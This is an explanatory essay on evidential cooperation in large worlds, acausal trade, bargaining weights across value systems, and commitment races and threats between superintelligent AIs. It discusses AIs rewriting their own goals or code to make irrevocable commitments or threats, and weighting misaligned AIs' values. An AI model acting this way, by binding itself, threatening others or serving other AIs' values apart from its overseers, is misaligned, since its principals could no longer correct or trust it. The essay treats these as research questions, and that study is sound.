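Agents sometimes have nothing to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, in separate universes with a hundred tons of steel each. Every ton of steel the queen turns into staples is a ton of paperclips lost, so they gain nothing by helping each other. In another of his examples, a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians wants new theorems but would have found anything we could prove for them.

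Helping also requires some idea of what the others want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so leaving out one of them could ruin the result. A mind with all of our values except a dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld is less worried, because the AI doesn't have to satisfy any one species. If alien values are spread fairly continuously, an AI that slightly misjudges what one civilisation wants will still produce something another wants, though such a mistake may benefit nobody if the values sit in small, separate clusters.

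An AI can cooperate with agents it can never meet only if they care about what happens everywhere in the universe, which rules out some of the agents that selection favours most. An agent that wants only its own descendants to spread gains nothing from anything done in our region, but an expansionist agent that wants more art everywhere would gain from art made here. The AI would therefore need to know which of an agent's values are universe-wide, as well as how much space the agent holds.

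The agents that the AI helps need not be able to help it back. Suppose Alice can give money only to Bob, Bob only to Charlie, and Charlie only to Alice. If they reason alike, Alice's gift to Bob is evidence that Charlie gives to her. Now suppose each of them can help either of the others, but Alice's choice is evidence only about Bob's, Bob's only about Charlie's, and Charlie's only about Alice's. Alice should then help Charlie, following the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about yours". If Bob follows the same rule, he helps Alice.

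### The two-group test

So far we have considered only what the AI itself gives up. But if the AI's choice is evidence about what other agents choose, that includes agents who share its values. When it spends resources on strangers, it should expect many of these allies to do the same, and by its own values their spending is also a loss.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, works out what follows. Divide the agents into group A, which shares the AI's values, and group B, which has other values. The AI should cooperate when

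n_B × r_AB × b > n_A × r_AA × c.

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of agents in each group. The correlation r_AB is how much more likely each member of B is to cooperate, given that the AI does, and r_AA is the same for the other members of A. The benefit b is what one cooperating member of B adds to A's values, and c is what one cooperating member of A takes away from them. The formula leaves out the AI's own cost, which is negligible when the groups are large. (In an infinite world, n_A and n_B would have to stand for how common each group is.)

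Suppose each group has a million members, r_AA is 10 percentage points, r_AB is 1 point, and c is 1. By cooperating, the AI gets evidence that 100,000 more of its allies cooperate, at a loss of c each, and that 10,000 more strangers do, for a gain of b each. So it should cooperate only if 10,000 × b is more than 100,000, which means b must be above 10. If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, the threshold would still be 10. In a large world, the decision depends mostly on the ratio between the correlations and hardly at all on their absolute strength.

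The members of B have to pass the same test from their side. With ten times as many agents in B, the AI's threshold would fall from 10 to 1, but B's would rise from 10 to 100. Numbers alone don't prevent a deal, however, if one group can scale its help up or down to make up for the difference. Finnveden shows that the group sizes then cancel, and a deal that benefits both groups exists whenever

(b_A / c_A) × (b_B / c_B) × (r_AB / r_AA) × (r_BA / r_BB) > 1,

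where b_A and c_A are the benefit and cost to A's values, and b_B and c_B are those to B's. If each group's correlation with the other is a tenth of its correlation with itself, the two benefit-to-cost ratios must multiply to more than 100.

A large world can make a deal possible where two lone agents would have none. In Finnveden's example, Alice wants paperclips, which cost her $6 each, but she can make staples for $1. Bob wants staples, and both items cost him $6. Alice can therefore make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while Bob can only swap one for one. If each one's cooperation makes the other's 10 percentage points more likely, the test for two lone agents gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far below the 1 needed for a deal. If there are instead equally vast numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and each agent's cooperation makes that of others in its own group 20 points more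 likely, the result is (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. Bob's group would have to make between two and three paperclips for every six staples it gets. A lone Alice gives up paperclips for certain in return for only a 10-point increase in the chance that Bob cooperates. In a large group, nearly all of the loss is also uncertain, because it consists of paperclips that other agents like her might give up.

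Nguyen and colleagues have a toy model with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can defect by taking $1 for its own values, or cooperate by spreading $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice raises the probability that each agent who shares your values chooses likewise by 0.2 percentage points, and the probability for every other agent by 0.1 points. Defecting is then worth about $21 to your values and cooperating about $30. Defecting would be better if your choice shifted the other agents' probability by less than about a third as much as it shifted your allies'.

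Nobody knows the real ratio. Nguyen thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter, though the explainer as a whole takes no position. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Oesterheld expects otherwise because the same decision theory can serve almost any goals. That shows that a paperclip maximiser could reason as the AI does, but not that many do. Whatever shaped an agent's values, such as evolution, culture or training, probably also shaped how it makes decisions.

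This also limits the evidentialist's wager, which strengthens the case for whatever EDT recommends. If the losses to one's allies outweigh the help from strangers, EDT recommends defecting, and a larger universe strengthens the case for defecting.

DiGiovanni's objection seems to deserve more weight than the objections about physics, but it need not defeat ECL completely. Some favours help the recipient far more than they set back the giver. An agent that has almost everything it wants can give up a little and lose almost nothing by its own values, while the first help given to a neglected cause may be worth hundreds of times as much to those who care about it. If the correlation with strangers is a hundredth of the correlation with allies, those favours could still be worth doing, though an even split of the galaxies would not be.

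### One act or a standing commitment

In the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, both players have the same two options, but distant agents face different choices. One may be deciding what to do with a galaxy and another how to train its first AI, and neither has an option labelled "cooperate". This makes it hard to infer anything about one agent's choice from the other's.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each agent see itself as making one abstract decision, whether to commit to cooperating with others who do ECL. Finnveden similarly treats the choice of a procedure as the act that correlates across agents. The AI would look for a joint policy under which every participant expects to do better than by pursuing only its own values, and then carry out its part. For this to work, very different agents must find the commitment an obvious one to consider, be able to make it, and be in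 similar positions when they do.

Deciding to be cooperative today doesn't bind an AI later. Suppose it makes the commitment and then has a chance to do a distant agent a large favour. What it does is evidence about agents in similar circumstances. But it already knows whether it made the commitment, so keeping it provides no new evidence about whether others made theirs. Under EDT, the AI may then have no reason to follow through, and if it can foresee this, its original decision did little to commit it.

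People could try to bind themselves indirectly, for instance by spending time among those with other values until they come to share some of them. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are choosing anything similar. It would also be rash to change one's values permanently because of an argument with this many uncertain steps. An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself, since it keeps following the policy that looked best at the start. ECL may therefore need updatelessness as well as EDT to guide a long series of decisions.

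Some agents would also prefer that nobody cooperated. In one of Finnveden's games, two players each have a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player's button costs it $1 and gives the other two $1 each, but no combination of presses and payments leaves the pair with at least $2 each and the third player with no loss. The pair do best by cooperating with each other and leaving the third player out. So adopting ECL may not be much the same decision for every agent.

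### How acausal trade differs

In ECL, an AI helps other agents because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose, and it doesn't need to predict any particular one of them. People often confuse this with acausal trade, in which agents who never interact predict each other, and the AI helps because it predicts that the other agent will help only if the AI does.

This makes acausal trade much more demanding. Each side needs a detailed model of the other, or perhaps even its source code. Oesterheld points out that two agents who each cooperate only if the other does can fall into a loop, because the first has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. Researchers have shown that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes escape this loop by proving that they will both cooperate. Humans can't do this with an alien they know nothing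 about, which is why most discussions of acausal trade concern superintelligent AIs.

Trade and ECL also call for different precautions. A trader wants to check that its partner is keeping the bargain, as a commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* observes, while ECL involves no checking. An AI following ECL also gains nothing by pretending to help, because if it does little while appearing generous, it gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same. A trader can gain by committing first and leaving the other side to adapt, which makes threats possible. It's less clear how an agent could exploit anyone this way under ECL, because no one is responding to its move.

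### What changes for a superintelligent AI

Humans today can do very little for a distant civilisation except influence what humanity's descendants and AIs will do. A superintelligent AI might control whole galaxies. By then it may have done most of what humanity wants done within its reach, so it would give up little by helping others. It might also work out what typical civilisations value by studying how minds and cultures evolve, while humans can only make broad guesses. All of this would let the AI do more for others relative to what it gives up. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively estimates that ECL makes such interventions 1.5 to 10 times as important, and that including distant misaligned AIs among the partners adds little to this.

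A superintelligent AI might also be able to bind itself in ways that people can't. It could rewrite its goals to give other values some weight, with a provision to change them back if it later found a mistake in the argument.

The effect on correlation is harder to predict. Oesterheld expects that two AIs built explicitly on the same decision theory may correlate more than two humans do, since human decisions also depend on mood and habit. DiGiovanni thinks the objection about shared values probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. If AIs with different goals are trained in different ways, they may well make decisions differently.

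Knowledge can also weaken the AI's reason to cooperate, as the messenger's report did in the prisoner's dilemma. Under EDT, a superintelligence that has already worked out what young civilisations do no longer has this reason to help them, because its own choice gives it no further evidence about theirs. Knowing what others value makes the AI's help more useful, but it may be hard to learn this without also learning what they have decided. A simulation of an alien civilisation detailed enough to reveal its values might also reveal whether it cooperates.

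## How much weight each kind of agent's values should get

An AI that accepts some cooperation with distant agents still has to decide how much weight to give a gain by each agent's values compared with a gain by humanity's. The choice matters because different agents might want the same galaxy filled with happy minds, art, proofs or monuments to an alien ancestor.

### Counting agents, galaxies or correlated choices

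Suppose a region contains 1,000 civilisations, of which 990 never leave their home systems. Nine expanded to build things they value, and each holds a million galaxies. The last is a pure expander with ten million galaxies. If the AI weights values by number of civilisations, those that stay at home get 99% of the weight. If it weights them by galaxies, the pure expander gets more than half. If it weights them by the help it can expect from agents whose choices correlate with its own, the nine builders may be the only ones that matter. The civilisations that stay at home may reason as the AI does, but they have almost nothing to give. The pure expander cares only about its own growth, so it has no reason to consider ECL.

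Selection for expansion matters most when agents' values are weighted by how many galaxies they own, because agents that expand win more territory. It matters less when the AI counts only agents whose choices are correlated with its own, and that count can leave out the largest agents in the universe. An AI that worked out what the average galaxy's owner wants and provided it would do many favours for agents whose conduct its own choice gives it no evidence about.

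Finnveden's rule for combining these counts is that when the AI serves some set of values, its influence is proportional to the number of agents who hold them, weighted by their power, times their average correlation with the AI. Power matters because an agent with a thousand galaxies can do more for humanity's values than an agent with one star. Lower correlation reduces the influence, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy.

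The correlated agents may be unusual even among those willing to cooperate. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim argues that two agents' decisions match only if they have compatible decision theories, process evidence alike and have seen compatible evidence. Agents with nothing in common would rarely meet all these conditions, so a match usually comes from a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which tends to produce similar values too. For example, Alice after lunch is more likely to match Alice before lunch than a random cooperator from another part of the universe.

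Alice before lunch is the obvious answer, but such near-copies are rare. As in the two-group test, what matters is the ratio of the AI's average correlation with strangers to its average correlation with allies, and the lunch example doesn't establish that ratio. Jim's practical conclusion is more convincing, at least for humans. Someone who can't tell which strangers match them, or what those strangers want, will probably do best by serving their own values.

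### One sum for everyone

Treutlein treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem. Such a problem consists of players, the combinations of payoffs they could produce together, and a disagreement point, which is what they get without a compromise. Agents in ECL never negotiate, but they still have to settle on a division of effort, and similar agents are more likely to settle on the same one if it is a natural choice.

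In his first example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gains 1 from every unit either of them spends on her values. Bob has diminishing returns, with x units spent on his values in one place worth √(2x) to him. If each serves only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each instead spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.85. Both gain because the first units Alice spends on Bob's values are worth much more to him than the last ones he would have spent himself.

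They spend the same amount on Bob because both are maximising the same sum, Alice's payoff plus about 1.92 times Bob's. Treutlein proves more generally that if payoffs add up across regions and everyone can adjust their effort smoothly, agents who maximise different weighted sums always miss some change that would make them all better off. Suppose Alice can give Bob 3 for every 1 she gives up, while Bob can give Alice 1 for every 1 he gives up. If Alice gives up 1 and Bob gives up 2, both end up 1 better off. Such opportunities disappear only when their rates of exchange are equal. Oesterheld makes a similar argument against helping others while still favouring one's own values. Two agents who do this will each sometimes take a gain for themselves when they could have given the other a slightly larger one, and over many such choices both lose.

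The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utilities have no natural unit, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its preferences. One option is to rescale every agent's utilities to the same range, or the same variance, and then add them up. Oesterheld objected to using the same range because a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would devote half their fortune to the beggar's wishes and get little back. He thought equal variance was more promising.

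Treutlein shows that equal variance can fail in the same way. In his counterexample, the first player can give up 1 to give the second player 3. The second player's only alternative to its current action would make both worse off, so it has nothing to offer in return. Their payoffs have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, and the total is highest when the first player makes the gift. The first player would then lose 1 and get nothing, so it has no reason to join.

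Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. It yields the 1.85 units in Alice and Bob's bargain. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein favours Nash's solution, partly because more arguments lead to it, so distant agents seem more likely to find it.

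The two solutions also differ in whether values get more weight when more agents hold them. Suppose three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have identical values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the values that the two share, as it would if only one player held them, while Nash's gives them two-thirds.

Both solutions depend on what the agents would do without a compromise, which is hard to define when no one ever negotiates. A compromise can also be unstable, because some agents might do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. Treutlein shows that this can happen with the Nash solution. If the agents left behind go back to serving only their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

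Whether rational agents would do their part depends on which kind of equilibrium we use. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is best given what the others do, so distant agents serve themselves. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a shared belief about how everyone's choices are correlated, under which each choice a player might make has the best expected result, given what it reveals about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies if each player expects the other to match their choice. But Treutlein proves that every outcome at least as good for everyone as the Nash equilibrium also qualifies. So cooperation can be rational, though dependency equilibria permit a huge range of weights.

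### When nobody knows who else exists

Alice and Bob know each other's values and resources, whereas an AI can only guess what distant agents are like. In the fuller version of Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, made up of its values and opportunities. Each agent knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the types of others.

If two types of agent are equally common in everyone's prior beliefs, and spending on either type's values has square-root returns, the gains from compromise depend on p, the probability an agent gives to any other agent being of the opposite type. This can be below a half because an agent may take its own type as evidence about what others are like. At p = 1/2, the best compromise is for everyone to split their resources equally between the two types' values, and each type expects 41% more than it would from selfishness. At p = 1/4, each agent gives the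 other type's values 10% of its resources, and the expected gain is only 5%. At p = 1/10, it gives about 1% and gains about 0.6%. The gains fall roughly with the square of p. Treutlein finds that they fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

The agents now favour their own values and yet waste nothing. This is consistent with the theorem because they jointly maximise a sum of expected payoffs, and each type forms its own expectations. If Bob's type thinks that agents like Alice are rare, Alice's help adds little to the payoff Bob expects, so in a good compromise she does less for him. Treutlein adds that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate. A low correlation therefore reduces the weight of an agent's values much as rarity does.

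### Four groups with invented numbers

Suppose, for example, that an AI acting for humanity divides the universe's resources among four groups. The correlations in the table are scaled so that the AI's correlation with agents who share humanity's values is 1. Each group's weight is its share times its correlation, divided by 0.18, the sum of these products for all four groups.

| Whose values | Share of resources | Relative correlation | Product | Weight |
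|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's own | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Reflective evolved aliens' | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Misaligned AIs' | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 11% |
| Pure expanders' | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Pure expanders get no weight for their values, even though they hold twice as much as agents with humanity's values. Holding more would not change the other groups' weights. If pure expanders had 60% of everything and the other groups shrank in proportion, those weights would still be 56%, 33% and 11%. Selection for expansion affects the weights only by changing the balance among agents that care about distant places.

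Other changes matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Humanity | Aliens | Misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Agents with humanity's values hold 1%, not 10% | 10% | 67% | 22% |
| Correlations with strangers are 100 times weaker | 99% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Misaligned AIs correlate as well as aliens do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone except pure expanders correlates perfectly | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

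If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, something like the 99% row applies and the AI should mostly serve humanity. The 10% row is less favorable to humanity. If what people want on reflection is very specific, few agents elsewhere will want the same, and even modest correlations with strangers could then make human values a minor part of the compromise.

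For most purposes, the AI needs to know how quickly returns diminish, as well as the weights, to decide how to divide its resources. With logarithmic returns, it would divide them in the same proportions as the weights. With square-root returns, it would exaggerate the differences between the weights, giving 71% to humanity's values, 26% to the aliens' and 3% to the misaligned AIs'. With constant returns, it would give everything to humanity's values, except where a resource could do more than five-thirds as much for the aliens'.

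The example also assumes that one can compare gains across value systems, that the AI can help each group equally easily, and that the groups' values don't overlap. It treats "reflective evolved aliens" as all wanting one thing, but their 33% would be split among many species, and the AI could serve them together only where they agree.

### What cooperators probably want

Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators value, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures change. The conditions for cooperating also give evidence, because a cooperator has to care about the state of the world and not only about its own acts or feelings. Otherwise, nothing anyone does elsewhere could benefit it.

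This need not exclude most people, because those who don't favour consequentialism can still care about results. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 44.1% favoured ethics based on duties or character, but 68.2% said they would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. People also care whether others follow moral rules. Someone who refuses to lie usually prefers a world with fewer liars, and an AI could act on that preference in places that person will never see. So the compromise might include honesty and fairness as well as welfare, though this evidence comes only from humans.

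When the AI can't identify particular values, it can favour conditions that many agents would want. Oesterheld recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Finnveden makes the more basic guess that aliens probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to quarrelsome ones.

For a group of correlated agents, a value that everyone holds weakly can also matter more than values that each holds strongly and nobody else shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. If each person values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations, anyone deciding alone will choose the simulations. But if they all choose the shared good,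 each gets the equivalent of a thousand galaxies of simulations instead of one.

Dislike of suffering may be such a value. Some people think that a good future has to get many specifically human details right, whereas suffering is bad however it comes about. To illustrate the rule, Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share a person's idea of suffering as share that person's idea of a good future, but that the larger group correlates with the person half as strongly on average. ECL would then make work against suffering five times as valuable relative to work on a good future. The rule also weights agents by their power, so selection for expansion could cancel this gain. If caring about suffering slows expansion so much that the agents who care each hold a fifth as much territory, the factor of five disappears.

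The best evidence about strangers' values comes from disagreements among people, because a value that some humans hold is one that minds like ours can come to hold elsewhere. Finnveden considers people who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent terrible ones. He asks how much evidence a favour from someone in one camp to the other gives that distant members of the other camp will return it. The argument for ECL looks much the same from both sides, which suggests that the favour is nearly as much evidence about the other camp as about one's own. But a person's choice may be evidence mainly about people who feel the same way about such arguments, and those people may tend to share that person's values. Balancing these considerations, he thinks his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so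 he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. He would be surprised if ECL justified caring more than half as much about the values of random aliens as about his own.

### Evolved aliens and misaligned AIs

Finnveden's estimate that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to benefit distant civilisations starts from how much one would care about them anyway. Call this f, on a scale where one's own values count as 1. He gives a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, for instance a concern for pleasure, in which case he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values share them. Otherwise his values are complicated, and he would care about other civilisations' values 10% as much as his own. So

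f = 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 ≈ 0.18.

Now let r be the average correlation with civilisations that don't share one's values, divided by the average correlation with those that do. ECL multiplies the importance of helping a random civilisation by

1 + r × (1 − f)/f.

He feels clueless about r but tries 1/3, which raises the weight on a random civilisation's values by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.18 to 0.45. His range of 1.5 to 10 for this factor is a guess at where more thought would lead.

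The factor is largest for people who cared least to begin with. It would be about 17 if f were 0.02, but only 1.3 if f were 0.5. The factor also depends on r, the disputed ratio of correlations. If r were 0.01 instead of 1/3, ECL would add only 5% to the importance of helping.

These figures exclude misaligned AIs, though an AI that faithfully serves an alien species counts with the aliens. Finnveden doubts that misaligned AIs control many more civilisations than evolved species and the AIs that serve them, and sees a weaker case that our decisions correlate with those of misaligned AIs, so including them would at most double the importance of helping distant civilisations. Their minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours than aliens' do. They may also lack universe-wide values or have no interest in ECL. For similar reasons, Finnveden thinks ECL is unlikely to reduce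 the value of preventing an AI takeover on Earth by more than half.

But these comparisons are with human beings. A superintelligent AI that acts for humanity might have more in common with a misaligned superintelligence than with a species that has only just invented computers. Both may be products of machine learning that control galaxies and are choosing what to build there. That would be a reason to raise the misaligned AIs' correlation in the example above, perhaps to the aliens' 0.2, which would triple the AIs' weight to 33%. The argument therefore seems to allow the strange result that people today should mostly cooperate with evolved aliens while their AI should cooperate as much with misaligned AIs built by other species.

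Even then, misaligned AIs would be hard partners to help if their aims vary more than those of evolved species, because any single favour would benefit the group less.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

The weight human values should get depends heavily on how common they are, but humanity knows of no civilisation besides its own. Whether that single example is evidence that such values are common is a question in anthropics, the study of what one can infer from existing as a particular kind of observer.

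Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. In the first, the world is small, with 10 billion agents, 10% of whom share humanity's values. In the second, it is large, with a trillion agents, 1% of whom do. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if one were a random member of all the agents that exist. Having human values is then ten times as likely in the small world, so that world's probability rises to 91%, and the expected share of agents with human values is 9.2%. Under the self-indication assumption, one favours a theory in proportion to how many observers like oneself it contains. The large world has 10 billion agents with human values and the small one has 1 billion, so the large world's probability rises to 91% and the expected share is 1.8%. For an agent that doesn't update on its own existence, the expected share is 5.5%.

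The disagreement matters less for action than one would expect from these numbers, because under EDT the large world counts for more in the AI's decision even when it is improbable. The AI should compare the expected number of agents with human values to the expected number of agents overall. If the AI's correlation with each kind of agent is the same in both worlds, human values have a share of 1.8% under self-sampling, 1.0% under self-indication and 1.1% with no updating. An AI that ignored the difference in size between the worlds would give humanity's values several times too much weight.

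Treutlein's agents update on their own type before choosing a compromise, though he notes that whether they should is open to debate. Oesterheld argues for fixing the weights beforehand. In his example, two agents are about to share control of a distant machine that will make either strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send either one unit of cake to itself or 1.2 units to the other. If they commit to weighting their utilities equally before they know the flavour, whoever likes the flavour better gets all 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to that agent, and the other gets nothing, for an average of 2.2 each. If they wait to learn the flavour and then choose weights that seem fair to both, each sends 1.2 units to the other and the average is 1.8. Without any cooperation, it is 1.5.

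An AI that applied this thoroughly would give human values the weight it would have given them before learning that humans built it. In some worlds humanity would be the agent that gets no cake. People might well reject such a policy on reflection, and an AI acting on their behalf would then have to reject it too. Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much once agents have taken a few basic facts into account, because a large shift would require broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse. No human has that knowledge, but a superintelligent AI might acquire some of it, so it matters whether the AI settles its weights before or after it does.

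## Commitments, threats and deals

An AI can give other agents' values some weight without responding to anything those agents do, but in bargaining each side's conduct depends on what it expects from the other. The other side may be a neighbour, a rival the AI has yet to meet, or a civilisation it can only predict. In each case, both sides could gain from a deal yet fail to agree on its terms, and end up worse off than if either had given way.

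### Trade by mutual prediction

Suppose an AI from Earth could build an archive of alien music, at a cost of 1 by human values. An agent in an unreachable region wants such archives to exist everywhere, and it could relieve suffering where it is, which would be worth 3 by human values. An acausal trade between them would take these steps:

1. Each works out, from physics and from how minds develop, that agents like the other probably exist.
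2. Each works out what the other wants and what it could do in return.
3. Each predicts how the other makes decisions, and especially whether it would help an agent that gives nothing back.
4. Each settles on helping only if it predicts that the other will help on the same condition.
5. Each does its part, and neither ever finds out whether the other did.

The third step is the hardest. The AI has no reason to trade with an agent that would relieve the suffering anyway, or with one that never would. It has to find agents that will help only if it helps them, and that can predict it well enough to tell whether it would cheat. If p is the probability that all this holds, the trade is worth 3p − 1, so p must be above a third for the trade to be worthwhile. Suppose the other agent has to exist, want the archive, be able to relieve the suffering, help only in return, and predict the AI correctly.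 If each of these has an independent 80% chance, p is about 0.328, which is slightly too low.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simple case in which players can read each other's instructions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's instruction is to cooperate if the other's instruction is identical and to defect otherwise. Neither player can then gain by changing their own instruction. But two civilisations that have never met are unlikely to write identical instructions, so real traders would need to recognise a matching policy even when it is written differently.

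### The race to commit first

Two agents that predict each other perfectly still have to settle the terms of a deal, and the one that binds itself first may be able to dictate them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send an army to demand it, or refrain. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

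| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a form of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If Aliceland commits to demanding and Bobbesia learns this before choosing, Bobbesia gives way because 0 is better than −3, and Aliceland gets 2. Bobbesia wants to do the same to Aliceland, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. If both do so, they go to war and each gets −3.

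Being able to make commitments only moves the problem to an earlier stage, because the choice between binding yourself now and waiting has the same four payoffs as the choice between demanding and refraining. The game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each country demands with probability 1/4. Demanding and refraining are then both worth 0.75 on average, and war breaks out with probability 1/16.

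Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AIs could get caught in commitment races. The order in which agents learn about each other matters, not the calendar date. An AI built this century could win against a civilisation a billion years older if that civilisation worked out the AI's policy before settling its own. These races are dangerous because they reward agents for committing while they still know very little and are most likely to choose badly.

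*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes the opposite view. An agent might try to win by turning itself into a "rock" that carries an ultimatum and is too simple to negotiate with. According to the post, this gains nothing, because others will deal with the intelligent agent that made the rock. That seems a good reason to ignore some ultimatums. But the post also compares committing before you read the other side's commitment to a game of Chicken, and two equally intelligent drivers can't determine which of them should swerve through intelligence alone.

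Delays in verifying commitments make the problem worse. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AIs, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands are incompatible. But each may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so make its own demand unconditional.

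### How an EDT agent loses influence by learning

Free information ordinarily can't hurt a decision-maker, who can always ignore it. But it can hurt an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) when others predict what the agent will do.

Suppose Bobbesia predicts Aliceland perfectly and moves first. If Aliceland will demand the desert whatever happens, Bobbesia foresees this and sends no army, and Aliceland gets 2. If Aliceland will give way to an army, Bobbesia sends one, and Aliceland gets 0. Before it looks across the border, Aliceland should therefore decide to demand the desert, because under EDT that decision is excellent evidence that Bobbesia has sent no army. Once Aliceland has looked and seen an army, its choice is no longer evidence about what Bobbesia did. It would now get −3 by demanding and 0 by giving way, so it gives way. Bobbesia can foresee this too, so it sends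 the army. Although looking has no direct effect on its payoff, Aliceland gets 0 instead of 2 because it looked before deciding.

An acausal trade can fail in the same way. If the AI predicts the distant agent in enough detail to learn that the agent will relieve the suffering, the AI no longer has a reason under EDT to build the archive. The distant agent foresees this and does not relieve the suffering. To trade, the AI must know enough about the other agent to judge what terms it would accept, but settle its own policy before it knows what the other agent has decided.

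An EDT agent can protect itself from harmful information by refusing to look at it, by committing itself before it looks, or by becoming updateless. All three mean deciding in ignorance, which is what makes commitment races dangerous. Finnveden says that no formalised decision theory is immune to harm from information. He suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and the people in charge of them are more competent. But such an AI would be badly prepared if it had to bargain sooner than expected.

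### Whether selection favours threats

A threat is an announcement that you will harm another agent, in a way you would not otherwise want to, unless it gives you something. If agents that make threats win more territory, an AI should expect to meet many such agents.

The Demand Game gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Suppose the payoffs measure territory, each civilisation passes its habits on to its colonies, and a share x of civilisations always demand. A civilisation that demands then gains 2 − 5x on average, and one that refrains gains 1 − x. Demanding does better while it is rare, but demanders meet each other more often as x grows, and the advantage disappears at x = 1/4. If the losses from war were ten times as large, it would disappear at about x = 1/31.

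Selection for making threats requires many encounters between agents, and a civilisation that expands mostly into empty galaxies may have only a few neighbours. This selection was probably stronger earlier, when states and companies on the same planet dealt with each other constantly. Threats against unreachable agents win no territory, so selection for expansion does not directly favour them. Some agents might still make such threats to change what happens in distant places.

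Among humans, devastating threats are fairly rare because victims retaliate and others hear about it. Kokotajlo doubts that these deterrents will protect AIs. An AI making a threat could make its commitment irrevocable by changing its own code, and it might be out of reach of retaliation. An AI that gave in might not expect to meet anyone else who would find out. This last point applies fairly well to two civilisations that meet at a border.

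To put pressure on an aligned AI, an agent would have to threaten something that humans care about, for instance by creating minds that suffer. If humans care about what happens everywhere in the universe, even an agent in an unreachable region could do this. Kokotajlo writes that if an aligned AI got into fights with other value systems across the universe, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

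### Refusing threats without refusing bargains

If an AI never gives in to threats, and others can predict this, then threatening it uses resources and gains nothing. But to follow this policy, the AI has to recognise a threat. Suppose a neighbour asks for 60% of an unclaimed cluster of galaxies and says that otherwise it will race for all of it. If it would have raced anyway, this is hard bargaining rather than a threat. If it says instead that it will burn the cluster, that is a threat from a civilisation that wants to live there, but not from a pure expander that burns galaxies for speed wherever it goes. To tell the difference, the AI has to know what the neighbour would have done if nobody could respond to it, and it may know almost nothing about the neighbour's values. The neighbour also has a reason to pretend that it would burn the cluster anyway, so that the AI doesn't treat its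 demand as a threat.

An AI could avoid this question by refusing any demand for more than a fair share, but what counts as fair is also disputed. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, they go to war. The two solutions give different splits when two of three parties have identical values, so that pair could think it was asking for its fair share while the third party thought it was resisting extortion.

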